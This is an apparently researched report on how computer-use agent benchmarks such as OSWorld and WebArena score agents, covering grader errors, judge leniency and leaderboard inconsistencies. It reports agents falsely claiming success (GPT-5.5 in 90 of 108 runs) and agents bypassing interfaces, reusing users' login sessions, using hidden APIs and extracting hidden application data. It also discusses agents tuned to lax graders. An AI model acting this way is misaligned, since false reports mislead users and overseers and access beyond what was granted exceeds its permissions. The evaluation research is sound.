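| 9 | Policy document | Found the account code for each type of expense |
| 10 | MailHub | Opened an inbox with emails about the conference, the flights and two Airbnb stays |
| 102 | MailHub | Read a receipt that lists a nightly rate, a service fee and taxes before the total of $2,353.99 |
| 139 | ExpenseFlow | Opened an old claim to find the employee number and cost centre |
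| 249 | VaultBank | Checked the flights and stays against the bank charges |
| 274 | Terminal | Ran a script to assemble three documents of evidence |
| 290 | ExpenseFlow | Filled in the first page of the new claim |
| 492 | ExpenseFlow | Submitted the claim |

The difficulty is in carrying the right details from one program to the next, such as a code from step 9 that the agent needs for a form at step 290. No single step is very hard. The task also includes an email that arrives partway through and changes the claim, and an inconsistency that the agent should raise with the user.

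The agent scored 0.76 out of 1. It used the wrong location for a daily allowance and left some images out of the attachments. An accounts department might well send the claim back, and the user would have to find the mistakes after the agent had submitted it.

### Binary completion and partial score

Each task has an average of 27.25 checkpoints, which are separate requirements for the final state. The annotators gave more weight to the checkpoints that were harder or mattered more. Here is an invented expense claim with just five:

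| Checkpoint | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Employee number and cost centre | 0.05 | Yes |
| Flight amounts and codes | 0.25 | Yes |
| Hotel amounts and codes | 0.25 | Yes |
| Daily allowance for the right city | 0.25 | No |
| Complete attachments | 0.20 | Yes |

The agent met four of the five checkpoints but scored 0.75, not 0.80, because the one it missed carries a quarter of the weight.

For task $i$, let $w_{ij}$ be the weight of checkpoint $j$, with the weights adding up to 1, and let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if the agent met that checkpoint and 0 if it didn't. The task score is:

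$$
s_i = \sum_j w_{ij}c_{ij}
$$

The benchmark then combines the scores for $n$ tasks in two ways:

$$
\text{Partial score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i
\qquad
\text{Binary completion} = \frac{\text{number of tasks with } s_i=1}{n}
$$

The two measures can rank agents differently. Suppose two agents attempt the same four tasks:

| Task | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Expense claim | 0.75 | 1.00 |
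| Visa application | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Purchase orders | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Video edit | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| **Partial score** | **75%** | **60%** |
| **Binary completion** | **25%** | **50%** |

Agent A does more of the work, but Agent B finishes twice as many jobs. A user who plans to check and complete everything might prefer A. If nobody will check the results, B is the better choice, although half its jobs would still be wrong.

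The partial score also doesn't show how much work remains. Correcting a city name takes seconds if you know it's wrong, but finding the mistake might require going through all the receipts again. Because the grader checks only the final state, an agent doesn't have to meet the checkpoints in order. It can get the beginning of a task wrong and still earn credit for the end, according to Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a write-up of a talk by Yuan.

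Scripts grade most checkpoints. A model judge grades those that are hard to script, such as whether an edited image looks right. These checkpoints contribute 11.5% of the total score. Yuan and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and found that it agreed with human verdicts 98.5% of the time on 20 tasks. Separate checks test for harmful side effects, but these don't lower the main score.

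### Results at launch

Yuan and colleagues gave each model up to 500 steps per task. Some runs used batching, which lets a model send several commands in one step. The last column below divides the average cost of an attempt by the binary completion rate, rounded to the nearest $5:

| Model | Binary | Partial | Cost per attempt | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 | $350 |
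| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 | $185 |
| GPT-5.5, batched | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 | $195 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, single commands | 18.5% | 49.3% | $76.10 | $410 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, single commands | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.30 | $270 |
| Kimi 2.6, single commands | 4.6% | 22.1% | $6.60 | $145 |
| MiniMax M3, single commands | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 | $50 |

GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than the batched Opus 4.7 but completed fewer tasks. Opus 4.8 did best on both measures, but a full run of 108 tasks cost about $7,800. MiniMax M3 cost the least per completed task but completed only five tasks. Anyone using these agents for real work would also have to pay a person to check which jobs were complete.

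GPT-5.5 rarely failed because it ran out of steps. It completed about the same share of tasks with a limit of 150 steps as with 500. A review of its 108 runs found that it stopped too early or wrongly reported success in 90, and ran short of steps or time in one. GPT-5.5 labelled the runs itself, but people checked the labels. Every model studied spent less than 7% of its activity recovering from mistakes or repairing them.

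Completion fell sharply as tasks got longer. To estimate each task's length, two annotators chose a range of times, and the researchers took the geometric mean of the midpoints. If one chose 1–2 hours and the other 2–5 hours, for example, the estimate would be $\sqrt{90 \times 210}$, or about 137 minutes. The table shows binary completion by length:

| Estimated time for a person | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
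|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 45–90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| 90–137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 137–163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 0% |
| 163 minutes or more | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The breakdown leaves out Opus 4.8, the strongest model, and has only 17 tasks in the longest group. Still, the four models it covers completed none of those tasks in 68 attempts, though they often made substantial partial progress.

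A strict pass mark makes this kind of fall likely, as it does in BFCL's multi-turn tests. If an agent had an independent 95% chance of meeting each checkpoint, it would complete about 25% of tasks with 27 checkpoints and about 8% of tasks with 50. Real checkpoints are not independent, since one wrong figure can spoil several fields.

### Easy for people, hard for agents

Length explains only part of the difficulty. Yuan and colleagues called a task easy for people if it should take less than 30 minutes, and easy for agents if five models had an average partial score above 0.7. Only 11.1% of the tasks that were easy for people were also easy for agents, and 44.4% were hard for agents, with an average partial score below 0.3.

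The published percentages are consistent with 9 easy, 61 medium and 38 hard tasks, for a total of 108. If so, one of the nine easy tasks was easy for agents, four were moderately difficult and four were hard. Nine tasks are enough to show that agents can fail at short tasks, but too few to estimate how often they would in ordinary work.

One reason is that the screen can change between an agent's screenshot and its click. In a hotel-booking task, a promotional pop-up drifts around the screen and covers the results. A person can follow it with the mouse and close it, but by the time an agent has found the close button in a screenshot and clicked, the button has moved. More careful reasoning can make this worse because it gives the pop-up more time to move. Some agents still finished the booking, and GPT-5.5 did so by bypassing the interface.

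Video tasks cause a similar problem. Agents usually extract still frames from a video instead of watching it as a person would. The frames show what appears on screen but not how quickly a title moves or how long a transition lasts.

### Five scores for Claude Opus 5

The launch results used the benchmark's 24 June 2026 release. Later corrections can change the tasks, websites or graders, so the maintainers label each official release separately and advise against comparing scores across releases. Another release followed on 8 August, and some developers have used only part of it or added their own fixes.

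Claude Opus 5 shows how much these choices can matter. It has at least five published scores:

| Published by | Tasks | Partial | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, in the Opus 5 system card | Earlier task files | 70.6% | Not listed |
| Anthropic, in the Fable 5.1 system card | August release with extra fixes | 75.4% | 39.6% |
| OpenAI, quoting the benchmark team's run | August release, offline tasks only | 70.2% | Not listed |
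| Snorkel AI, higher entry | Release not stated | 77.7% | 44.3% |
| Snorkel AI, lower entry | Release not stated | 68.3% | 31.4% |

The first partial score comes from Steel.dev. The last two come from the leaderboard on the *OSWorld 2.0* page of Snorkel AI, a company whose staff helped develop the benchmark. The leaderboard lists Opus 5 twice at every effort setting without explaining why. The duplicates may come from different releases.

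Anthropic's changes raised the scores of its older models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says the company started with the August release, added the benchmark team's later corrections, and fixed other problems it found in the setup and grading scripts. Anthropic reported those problems to the team, but the card doesn't list them or say how many tasks they affected. Anthropic also used Claude Opus 4.8 as the model judge, whereas the launch runs used Sonnet 4.6.

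Under these conditions, Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% partial and 41.7% binary, averaged over five runs. Anthropic re-ran Opus 5 and Fable 5 in the same way, so its comparison of the three models is fair. Opus 5's partial score rose 4.8 points from its earlier result, about twice Fable 5.1's lead over Opus 5. Fable 5's partial score rose 6.8 points, from the 66.1% that Steel.dev lists to 72.9%. Some of these increases could be normal variation between runs, but the changes to the tasks and grading probably explain most of them.

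Anthropic also put its own models at a disadvantage by scoring a task as zero when production safeguards blocked Fable 5.1 or Fable 5 during it. This suits readers who want to know how the product will behave, but it may understate what the models can do.

GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% is a partial-credit score on the offline tasks alone. On the same set, OpenAI lists 70.2% for Opus 5 and 65.7% for its own GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took about 40 minutes per task and Sol took 75.

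Fable 5.1's 77.9% and Astra's 72.6% come from separate comparisons, so the difference between them doesn't reliably show which model is better. Both comparisons include Opus 5, which can serve as a rough reference point. Astra scored 2.4 points higher than Opus 5 in OpenAI's comparison, and Fable 5.1 scored 2.5 points higher in Anthropic's. If those gaps held on the same tasks, the two models would be almost level. That is a big assumption, but it is safer than comparing the headline figures directly.

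### What happened to the missing tasks?

Many published binary scores can't come from one complete run of 108 tasks. Each task is worth 0.926 percentage points, so passing 47 gives 43.52% and passing 48 gives 44.44%. Snorkel AI's 44.33% for Opus 5 falls between them, but it does match 43 passes out of 97.

The table applies the same test to other scores. The fractions are inferences, based on the largest number of tasks up to 108 that gives the published percentage:

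| Result | Published binary score | Possible fraction | Score if missing tasks count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, launch | 20.6% | 22/107 | 20.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 batched, launch | 18.2% | 18/99 | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 max, higher entry | 44.33% | 43/97 | 39.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.3, Snorkel AI | 39.25% | 42/107 | 38.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 max, lower entry | 31.43% | 33/105 | 30.6% |
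| Claude Opus 5 extra-high, lower entry | 30.21% | 29/96 | 26.9% |

There is direct evidence that this happened at least once. In their analysis of agents' behaviour, Yuan and colleagues note that one of Opus 4.7's 108 scores was missing, so they calculated its success rate from the other 107 tasks and got 14.0%. The main results table lists 13.9%, which is consistent with dividing by all 108 tasks.

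The other gaps probably have a similar cause, such as crashed runs that produced no score. A fixed subset of the tasks could explain one unusual denominator, but not the range from 96 to 107. Some figures, including Snorkel AI's 27.34% for GPT-5.6 Sol, don't fit any single run of 108 tasks or fewer and may be averages over several runs.

If Opus 5's best entry really passed 43 of 97 tasks, its score on all 108 would be between 39.8%, if it failed the 11 missing tasks, and 50.0%, if it passed them all. The score is more likely to be near the lower figure if long or difficult tasks crash more often, but the leaderboard doesn't show which tasks are missing.

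Each of Anthropic's three binary scores matches a whole number of passes over five full runs. Fable 5.1's 41.7%, for example, matches 225 passes in 540 attempts. This is consistent with Anthropic having counted every task, but it is weak evidence, because about half of all percentages with one decimal place would also match a whole number of passes.

### The latest results

In early December 2026, the highest published scores were 44.3% for binary completion, by Opus 5, and 77.9% for partial score, by Fable 5.1. The doubt about missing tasks applies to the Opus 5 score. Snorkel AI's leaderboard had no entries for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra on 5 December.

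The table shows other recent results. Those for Simular Sai, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's run of Muse Spark come from Steel.dev:

| Model or agent | Tasks and method | Partial | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simular Sai | Simular's own agent system; release not stated | 73.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | August release, offline tasks | 72.6% | Not listed |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | August release, offline tasks | 70.5% | Not listed |
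| Muse Spark 1.3, Snorkel AI's entry | Release not stated | 69.6% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | August release, offline tasks; best of three runs | 69.2% | Not listed |
| Muse Spark 1.3, Meta's run | August release, Meta's own harness | 66.9% | 32.0% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | Snorkel AI's entry; release not stated | 62.0% | 26.9% |

The missing binary scores matter because a reader can't tell from partial scores which system completes the most tasks. Simular Sai, for example, has a higher partial score than either Muse Spark entry but completes fewer tasks. Steel.dev ranks systems by partial score, while Epoch AI charts binary completion, so the two sites can put different models first.

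Despite these problems, the improvement since June is too large for new releases and missing runs alone to explain. In the comparison table in Anthropic's Opus 5 system card, the partial-credit score rose from 55.7% for Opus 4.8 to 70.6% for Opus 5. MiniMax's binary score rose from 4.6% for M3 to 26.9% for M3.1 Flash, and both figures are consistent with scoring all 108 tasks.

Agents are also getting further on the tasks they don't finish. With completed tasks removed from the partial score, Opus 4.8 averaged 43% on its unfinished tasks at launch. Fable 5.1, scored under Anthropic's revised grading, left 58% of tasks unfinished and averaged 62% on them.

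## When the grader is wrong

A benchmark score counts the attempts that the grader passed, which may differ from the attempts that succeeded. When the best agents completed an eighth of OSWorld's tasks, a few dozen faulty tasks hardly mattered. Now that the top score is about 90%, the faulty tasks may outnumber the ones the best agents can't do.

### Four kinds of fault

One OSWorld task is to find the rental cars available at Boston's Logan airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month, sorted by number of seats. Epoch AI found that the grader also requires a time of noon on both days, although the instruction doesn't specify a time. An agent that finds the right cars for a 10 a.m. pickup is therefore marked as failed, which is a false negative.

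In another task, a spreadsheet opens at 260% zoom, and the user asks the agent to "zoom out a little bit" because the cells are too big. The grader checks only that the zoom level went down, so an agent that shrinks the sheet to an unreadable 10% passes. This is a false positive, a failed attempt that the grader marks as passed.

A third task depends on the computer's battery percentage. Linux keeps battery readings in a folder called `/sys/class/power_supply`, but Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* that this folder is empty on OSWorld's virtual machine. No agent can therefore complete the task in the environment supplied.

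The fourth example is an ambiguous instruction. The user wants the first text box aligned right on slide 3, centre on slide 4 and left on slide 5. This could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. On two of the slides, the box belongs to a group, so "the first textbox" could mean the top box or the whole group. One of Epoch AI's two reviewers considered the task hopelessly ambiguous. The other guessed that the user wanted to align the text in the top box, which is what the grader checks for.

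Each fault affects the score differently and needs a different repair:

| Fault | Effect on the score | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| False negative | Too low | Accept every result the instruction allows |
| False positive | Too high | Check everything the instruction requires |
| Broken task | Can't reach 100% | Fix the environment or drop the task |
| Ambiguous instruction | Depends partly on guessing | Rewrite the instruction or accept several readings |

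One OSWorld task asks for a price calculated from a table. The answer key has 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27. The grader therefore fails an agent that calculates the price correctly and passes one that makes the same mistake as the answer key.

### Errors in a tenth of OSWorld's tasks

Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of OSWorld's tasks are invalid. One reviewer examined every task, another gave a second opinion on a random sample, and Epoch AI based its estimate on how often they agreed. It noted that many AI benchmarks have a similar share of invalid tasks.

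In some of the invalid tasks, it's unclear whether the user wants the agent to do anything. In one, the user explains that Chrome always opens funbrain.com and asks, "What should I do?" Answering the question would be reasonable, but the grader passes the agent only if it changes the setting. Another task refers to an "IMDB Top 30 list" that the reviewers couldn't identify.

The 10% doesn't include the many instructions that are vague but allow a sensible guess. The reviewers found these hard to count because they disagreed about which guesses were sensible. Reviewers who knew more about the usual conventions for slides, images or code judged fewer instructions too vague for a sensible guess. An agent can therefore fail because it doesn't know these conventions, even if it can operate the software well.

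These faults remained after the July 2025 repairs, and it is unclear how many XLANG Lab has fixed since. The repairs did deal with many outdated website checks. Before the repairs, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that website changes had broken 13 of OSWorld's 46 Chrome tasks.

### Checking 150 failures again

Epoch AI examined tasks, whereas a July 2026 audit by Dong and colleagues examined agents' attempts at them. The audit checked whether graders had been right to fail 150 attempts on five benchmarks.

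The researchers used public recordings of the agents' reasoning, actions and screenshots. They took 57 from three agents' runs on OSWorld-Verified and the other 93 from AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent runs that experts had already labelled. They spread the sample across agents and, for OSWorld, across applications.

GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model independently labelled each of the 150 attempts as a genuine failure, a false negative, a broken task or unclear, and gave a cause for each genuine failure. Two groups of people then independently labelled 104 of the attempts, including all 74 on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause. The human labels decided those 104 cases, with a majority vote where the groups disagreed. The other 46 kept the label that both models had chosen.

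They found that 23 of the 150 verdicts were wrong, or 15.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. In 16 cases the agent had succeeded, and in 7 the task was broken. Another 5 cases were unclear. The results varied by benchmark:

| Benchmark | What the agent uses | Failures checked | False negatives | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Linux desktop | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
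| WebArena | Test copies of shops, forums and other sites | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | Similar sites, with tasks that depend on images | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | ServiceNow business software | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | The open web | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |

WebArena and AssistantBench have the same error rate for different reasons. WebArena's graders often look for particular text in the agent's answer. One agent correctly listed the five posts in a forum's top ten that recommended a single book, but the grader rejected the list. On AssistantBench, the live web caused the trouble. One agent looking for a place to eat got an error from DuckDuckGo, tried Google, and ran into a test designed to block bots.

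WorkArena's graders check specific records and fields in a database, which leaves less room for dispute. But 24 attempts are too few to show that its graders are always right. By the same method, zero errors in 24 attempts is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 14%, while WebArena's error rate could be anywhere from 10% to 42%.

The confidence intervals account for the small sample but not for disagreement among the labellers. On the 104 attempts that everyone labelled, Claude labelled 7.7% of the verdicts wrong, GPT-5.5 and one human group 13.5%, and the other human group 20.2%. These were unusually hard cases because the researchers had included every attempt on which the models disagreed. Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 detected 8 false negatives across the full set instead of 14, and Claude 6 instead of 10.

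The audit examined only failures, so it provides no evidence about how often these graders pass bad work and can't show whether the benchmarks' scores are too low or too high overall.

### Why the other attempts failed

In 122 cases the agent really had failed. Dong and colleagues classified each by the earliest mistake that made the attempt unsuccessful:

| Cause | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
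| Repeating an action that has no effect | 36 | 29.5% |
| Repeating a plan without finding an alternative | 20 | 16.4% |
| Not following the instruction | 18 | 14.8% |
| Clicking the wrong place or control | 9 | 7.4% |
| Stopping too early | 8 | 6.6% |
| Using a tool wrongly | 6 | 4.9% |
| Planning around a feature that doesn't exist | 5 | 4.1% |
| Not checking the result properly | 4 | 3.3% |
| Losing track of earlier information | 2 | 1.6% |
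| Other or unclear | 14 | 11.5% |

In one WorkArena attempt, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page continued to show "No Results". A harness could detect this with a simple check for repeated actions that leave the screenshot unchanged, although the check would have to allow for slow-loading pages.

Bad clicks appeared in most failures in the original OSWorld study but were the earliest mistake in only 7.4% of failures in the later one. The two studies counted different things on different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure how much clicking has improved. The causes are also less certain than the verdicts, since the two models agreed on 92.7% of verdicts but only moderately on causes.

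### Correcting a score

If you know how often a grader is wrong, you can estimate how often the agent really succeeded. Let $p$ be the reported pass rate, $g$ the share of passes that are wrong, and $f$ the share of failures that are wrong because the agent succeeded. Then:

$$
\text{True success} = p(1-g) + (1-p)f
$$

The first term keeps only the passes that were deserved, and the second adds the successes that the grader missed.

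Take an agent that scores 80% on OSWorld. The audit found 8 false negatives in 57 failures, so $f$ is about 0.14. This leaves out the broken tasks, because the agent didn't succeed on those. The audit has no figure for $g$, so suppose that 5% of passes are wrong:

$$
0.80 \times 0.95 + 0.20 \times 0.14 = 0.76 + 0.028 = 0.788
$$

The estimate of true success is 78.8%, close to the reported 80%, because the two kinds of error almost cancel out. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed value of $g$. True success would be 82.8% if no passes were wrong and 74.8% if 10% of them were. The reported score is too high whenever $g$ is above 3.5%.

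At this level, an error in $g$ changes the estimate four times as much as an equal error in $f$, because the agent has four times as many passes as failures. With only 57 failures in the sample, the 95% interval for $f$ runs from about 7% to 25%, but the estimate varies by less than four points across that range. The passes, which few researchers check, add more uncertainty.

Checking passes takes a lot of work. If reviewers sampled 100 passes and found five mistakes, the 95% interval for $g$ would still be about 2% to 11%. For an agent that scores 80%, that uncertainty alone leaves a range of about seven percentage points for the true success rate.

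AgentRewardBench offers some evidence about both errors for older web agents. *An Illusion of Progress* (2025) lists how well each benchmark's rule-based grader matched the experts' labels. On WebArena, 79.0% of the attempts that the grader passed were real successes, so $g$ was 21%. But the grader passed only 53.8% of the real successes. These figures imply that the grader failed more real successes than it passed failures, and that the agents succeeded about 1.5 times as often as their scores suggested.

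### Why wrong failures become more common

The share of failures that are wrong tends to rise as agents improve, even if nobody changes the grader. Suppose a grader rejects 5% of correct work and never passes bad work. For three agents attempting 100 tasks, the average results would be:

| Tasks really completed | Tasks passed | Tasks failed | Wrong failures | $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 71.5 | 1.5 | 2.1% |
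| 60 | 57.0 | 43.0 | 3.0 | 7.0% |
| 90 | 85.5 | 14.5 | 4.5 | 31.0% |

A better agent produces more correct work and fewer real failures, so correct work probably makes up a larger share of what the grader rejects. Using $f = 0.14$ from an audit of weaker agents may therefore understate how many of a leading agent's successes were marked as failures. The same reasoning suggests that $g$ should fall, since a stronger agent produces less bad work that the grader could pass by mistake. But $g$ could rise if agents become better at producing work that only looks finished.

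Graders can reject far more than 5% of correct work. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 four times on 165 WebArena tasks, varying the step limits and guidance, and reviewed every failure. In each run they found 9 to 14 successes that the grader had marked as failures, or 15.5% to 24.6% of the tasks GPT-5.5 had actually completed. They didn't review the passes, so the corrected scores may be too high.

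These errors can change what an experiment seems to show. When Gan and colleagues raised the limit from 15 steps to 25, GPT-5.5's official passes fell from 49 to 43, as if the extra steps had made it worse. After review, the totals were 58 and 57, so most of the apparent decline came from the grader.

### What 90% means when a tenth of tasks are invalid

If Epoch AI's estimate still holds, about 36 of OSWorld's 361 tasks are invalid and the other 325 are sound. An agent that scores 90% also passes about 325 tasks, but some of those may be invalid.

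If every agent fails the invalid tasks, this agent has passed all the valid ones and can't improve its score. If every agent passes the invalid tasks, this agent has passed 289 of the 325 valid ones, or 89%. Its score on the valid tasks could therefore be anywhere from 89% to 100%. Since OSWorld has both strict and lax graders, the true figure is probably in between.

Small gaps between leading agents are even harder to interpret. The Intelligence-Indeed Agent leads Claude Fable 5 by 90.2% to 86.0%, or about 15 tasks. That is less than half the estimated number of invalid tasks, so those tasks could account for the whole gap.

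An agent could score much above 90% only by passing invalid tasks. To score 97%, for example, it would have to pass at least 25 of the 36. It could do so through lax graders or lucky guesses, or because its developers had tuned it to what the graders usually accept, such as noon for every rental car.

### Repairing WebArena

In *WebArena Verified*, a team at ServiceNow, the business-software company, audited all 812 WebArena tasks to fix such faults. The team corrected reference answers and clarified ambiguous instructions, and reports that these repairs reduced false negatives by about 11% on the one agent it tested.

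Many of the original graders checked whether the agent's answer contained a particular piece of text. They could reject a correct answer in a different format or accept a wrong one that happened to contain the right words. The repaired version requires a structured answer and converts values to a standard form before comparing them, so "Jan" and "January" both match if the task asks for monthly order counts.

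The new graders also examine the traffic between the browser and the website. ServiceNow's documentation for *WebArena-Verified* describes an agent that opens the correct page but never reports the data the user asked for. The original grader passed this attempt because it checked only the page. The new one also requires the agent to state whether it was retrieving information, changing something or just navigating. Researchers can regrade an attempt later from the saved answer and traffic log, without running the website.

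The stricter format may cause its own false negatives. An agent that finds the right data but labels the task as navigation would presumably fail, even though a user wouldn't care about the label.

Using the repaired benchmark raises other problems. *Web$hell* (2026) could run only 789 of the 812 tasks because the Wikipedia data for the other 23 wouldn't download. The difficult subset, WebArena-Verified Hard, has 137 tasks according to the benchmark's paper and 258 according to its documentation, so a score on it should be reported with the task count.

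Some developers have made their own corrections. *Surfer 2* (2025), which describes a computer-use agent, fixed wrong labels in 71 WebArena tasks and changed how it used model judges. Those changes may well be right, but they make the agent's score hard to compare with results from the original test or ServiceNow's version.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues wrote a checklist to help developers find these faults before publishing a benchmark. It separates two requirements. Task validity means an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the skill the task is meant to test. Outcome validity means the grader passes an attempt if and only if the agent completed the task. The battery task lacks task validity, while the car-rental and zoom tasks lack outcome validity.

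For task validity, the checklist recommends writing a program that solves each task, to prove the task can be solved. It also recommends fully resetting the environment between attempts, keeping the answers where agents can't reach them, and investigating odd results. For example, if agents keep failing an easy task, the task may be broken.

For graders that compare final states, there are three main checks:

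- The answer key should include every state that a successful agent could produce.
- The grader should also inspect things that the agent was supposed to leave alone.
- The required change should be complex enough that an agent is unlikely to make it by accident.

The second check would catch an agent that moves one meeting correctly and deletes another.

"Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks" applies a checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity (whether success depends on the skill being tested), seven had problems with outcome validity (whether the grader correctly detects success), and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. An agent that did nothing would pass 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, because the right outcome in those tasks is an unchanged database. That is higher than the roughly 35% GPT-4o scored when the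 benchmark launched. On WebArena, faulty text matching and an unreliable model judge raised scores by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points.

The checklist also helped repair CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark. In one kind of attack, the agent gets a database to run a SLEEP command, which makes it pause. The grader only checked for the word SLEEP in the database log, so an agent could pass without making the command run. This flaw raised scores by 32.5 percentage points.

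A checklist can show that a grader has a weakness but not how often agents run into it, so a benchmark could satisfy most of the list and still have an unknown $g$. Zhu and colleagues therefore also ask developers to estimate the effect of any faults they can't remove.

### Can a model do the grading?

A model judge can accept an unexpected but correct solution that a rigid script would reject. But it can also pass a failed attempt because the agent falsely claimed success.

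AgentRewardBench tested 12 judges on web tasks and found none that did well on every benchmark. On WebArena, a judge built on OpenAI's o4-mini did only slightly better than the benchmark's own rule-based grader. According to *An Illusion of Progress*, 81.2% of the attempts the judge passed were real successes, compared with 79.0% for the rule-based grader, and it recognised 58.0% of all the successes, compared with 53.8%.

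*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 agent attempts from websites, phones, Windows and Linux. Three people labelled each attempt, and two senior reviewers settled any disagreements. Each judge received the agent's written reasoning, its actions and the last five screenshots.

Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate judge, at 89.7%. Every judge's most common error was accepting an incomplete task as a success, which made up two-thirds of all the judges' errors. On 284 especially difficult attempts, many of which human reviewers had disagreed about, Opus 4.8's accuracy fell to 69.7%. Marking every one of those attempts as a failure would have been about as accurate, since 70% of them were failures.

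The judges relied heavily on what the agent had written. Removing the agent's reasoning and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of verdicts. Varying which screenshots the judges saw changed average accuracy by less than half a point. This reliance helps explain the judges' leniency, because an agent that wrongly treats a task as finished will usually write that it is finished.

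A lenient judge helps weak agents most, because they give it more failures to accept. Opus 4.8 recognised 91.1% of successes and 88.9% of failures, while the older GPT-4o recognised 96.8% of successes but only 69.0% of failures. If those rates held for every agent, the two judges would report these scores:

| True success rate | Score from Claude Opus 4.8 | Score from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27.1% | 44.2% |
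| 50% | 51.1% | 63.9% |
| 80% | 75.1% | 83.6% |

Both judges make agents look more alike than they are. GPT-4o would more than double the weakest agent's score and shrink a true 60-point gap to about 39 points.

Using several judges barely helps because they tend to make the same mistakes. A majority vote among the top three was about one point more accurate than the best single judge. For 99% of attempts, at least one judge in the pool was right, but voting didn't reveal which one. Running the same judge again with some randomness changed 6% to 9% of its verdicts.

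A judge can do better if it gathers its own evidence. *VeriCUA* (2026) tested a verifier that inspects the application before deciding what to check. On OSWorld, an ordinary model judge wrongly passed 27.9% of failed attempts, while the new verifier passed 13.9%. The verifier reached a decision in only 78% of cases, with 88.7% accuracy, so someone would still have to review the rest.

The design of the judge can matter more than the model inside it. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) compared its own verifier with the judges from two earlier projects, WebVoyager and WebJudge. WebVoyager's judge passed at least 45% of failed attempts and WebJudge's at least 22%, while the new verifier passed almost none. Giving the older judges the new verifier's underlying model helped only modestly. The new verifier agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another.

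Reviewers can look for grading errors in attempts where a script and a model judge disagree. Sun and colleagues found that even the best judges disagreed with existing benchmarks' scripts on about a quarter of desktop attempts. Some of those disagreements were the judges' mistakes and others were probably the scripts', so reviewing them could uncover errors among both passes and failures. It would still miss any attempt that both graders got wrong, such as an unfinished job that looks complete on screen and passes a lax script.

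## Passing without the intended skill

An agent can fill in the blank cells of OSWorld's spreadsheet task with a short Python script. It deserves to pass because the resulting file is correct, but it hasn't shown that it can use a spreadsheet program.

### Scripts in place of clicks

Epoch AI estimates that an agent could complete about 15% of OSWorld's tasks using only a terminal. In some of these tasks, the user asks the agent to use the command line, for example to force-quit a frozen word processor. In others, the agent can choose. For example, it can install a VS Code extension by clicking through menus or by typing one command.

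In a further 30% of tasks, scripts can replace much of the clicking, especially in spreadsheets. Together these make up about 160 of the benchmark's 361 tasks. A model could therefore raise its score a good deal by getting better at Python without getting better at using a screen.

Withholding code tools doesn't fully prevent agents from writing code instead of clicking. Epoch AI found that Claude Sonnet 4, running in a harness without such tools, still installed two Python packages to copy contact details from a set of documents into a table. The leaderboard's division between bare models and agent systems therefore only roughly indicates which agents click and which write code.

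The team behind *OSWORLD 2.0* looked for more aggressive shortcuts in 216 runs, one by GPT-5.5 and one by Claude Opus 4.7 on each of the 108 tasks. The agents bypassed the visible interface in 72 runs, or 33%, and extracted hidden application data in 30, or 14%. A run can appear in several rows of this table:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| **Bypassed the visible interface** | **27** | **45** |
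| Changed the system's environment | 6 | 35 |
| Forced a program to close | 11 | 12 |
| Changed a program's internal state directly | 6 | 1 |
| Used a hidden API | 6 | 3 |
| Reused the user's login session | 7 | 5 |
| **Extracted hidden application data** | **16** | **14** |

GPT-5.5 worked mainly through code, APIs or files in 77 of its runs, compared with 15 for Opus 4.7, yet it had fewer bypasses. The reviewers evidently accepted most scripting as ordinary work, so the bypass figures don't measure how often the agents wrote code.

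### Is a shortcut good work?

Writing a script instead of using the graphical interface is often a reasonable way to complete a desktop task. Most people who ask for a filled-in spreadsheet don't care how the values got there, and would be pleased with an assistant who automated the job. Scripts can also take less work and be less prone to mistakes than hundreds of clicks. A benchmark that failed every script would therefore penalise agents for working sensibly.

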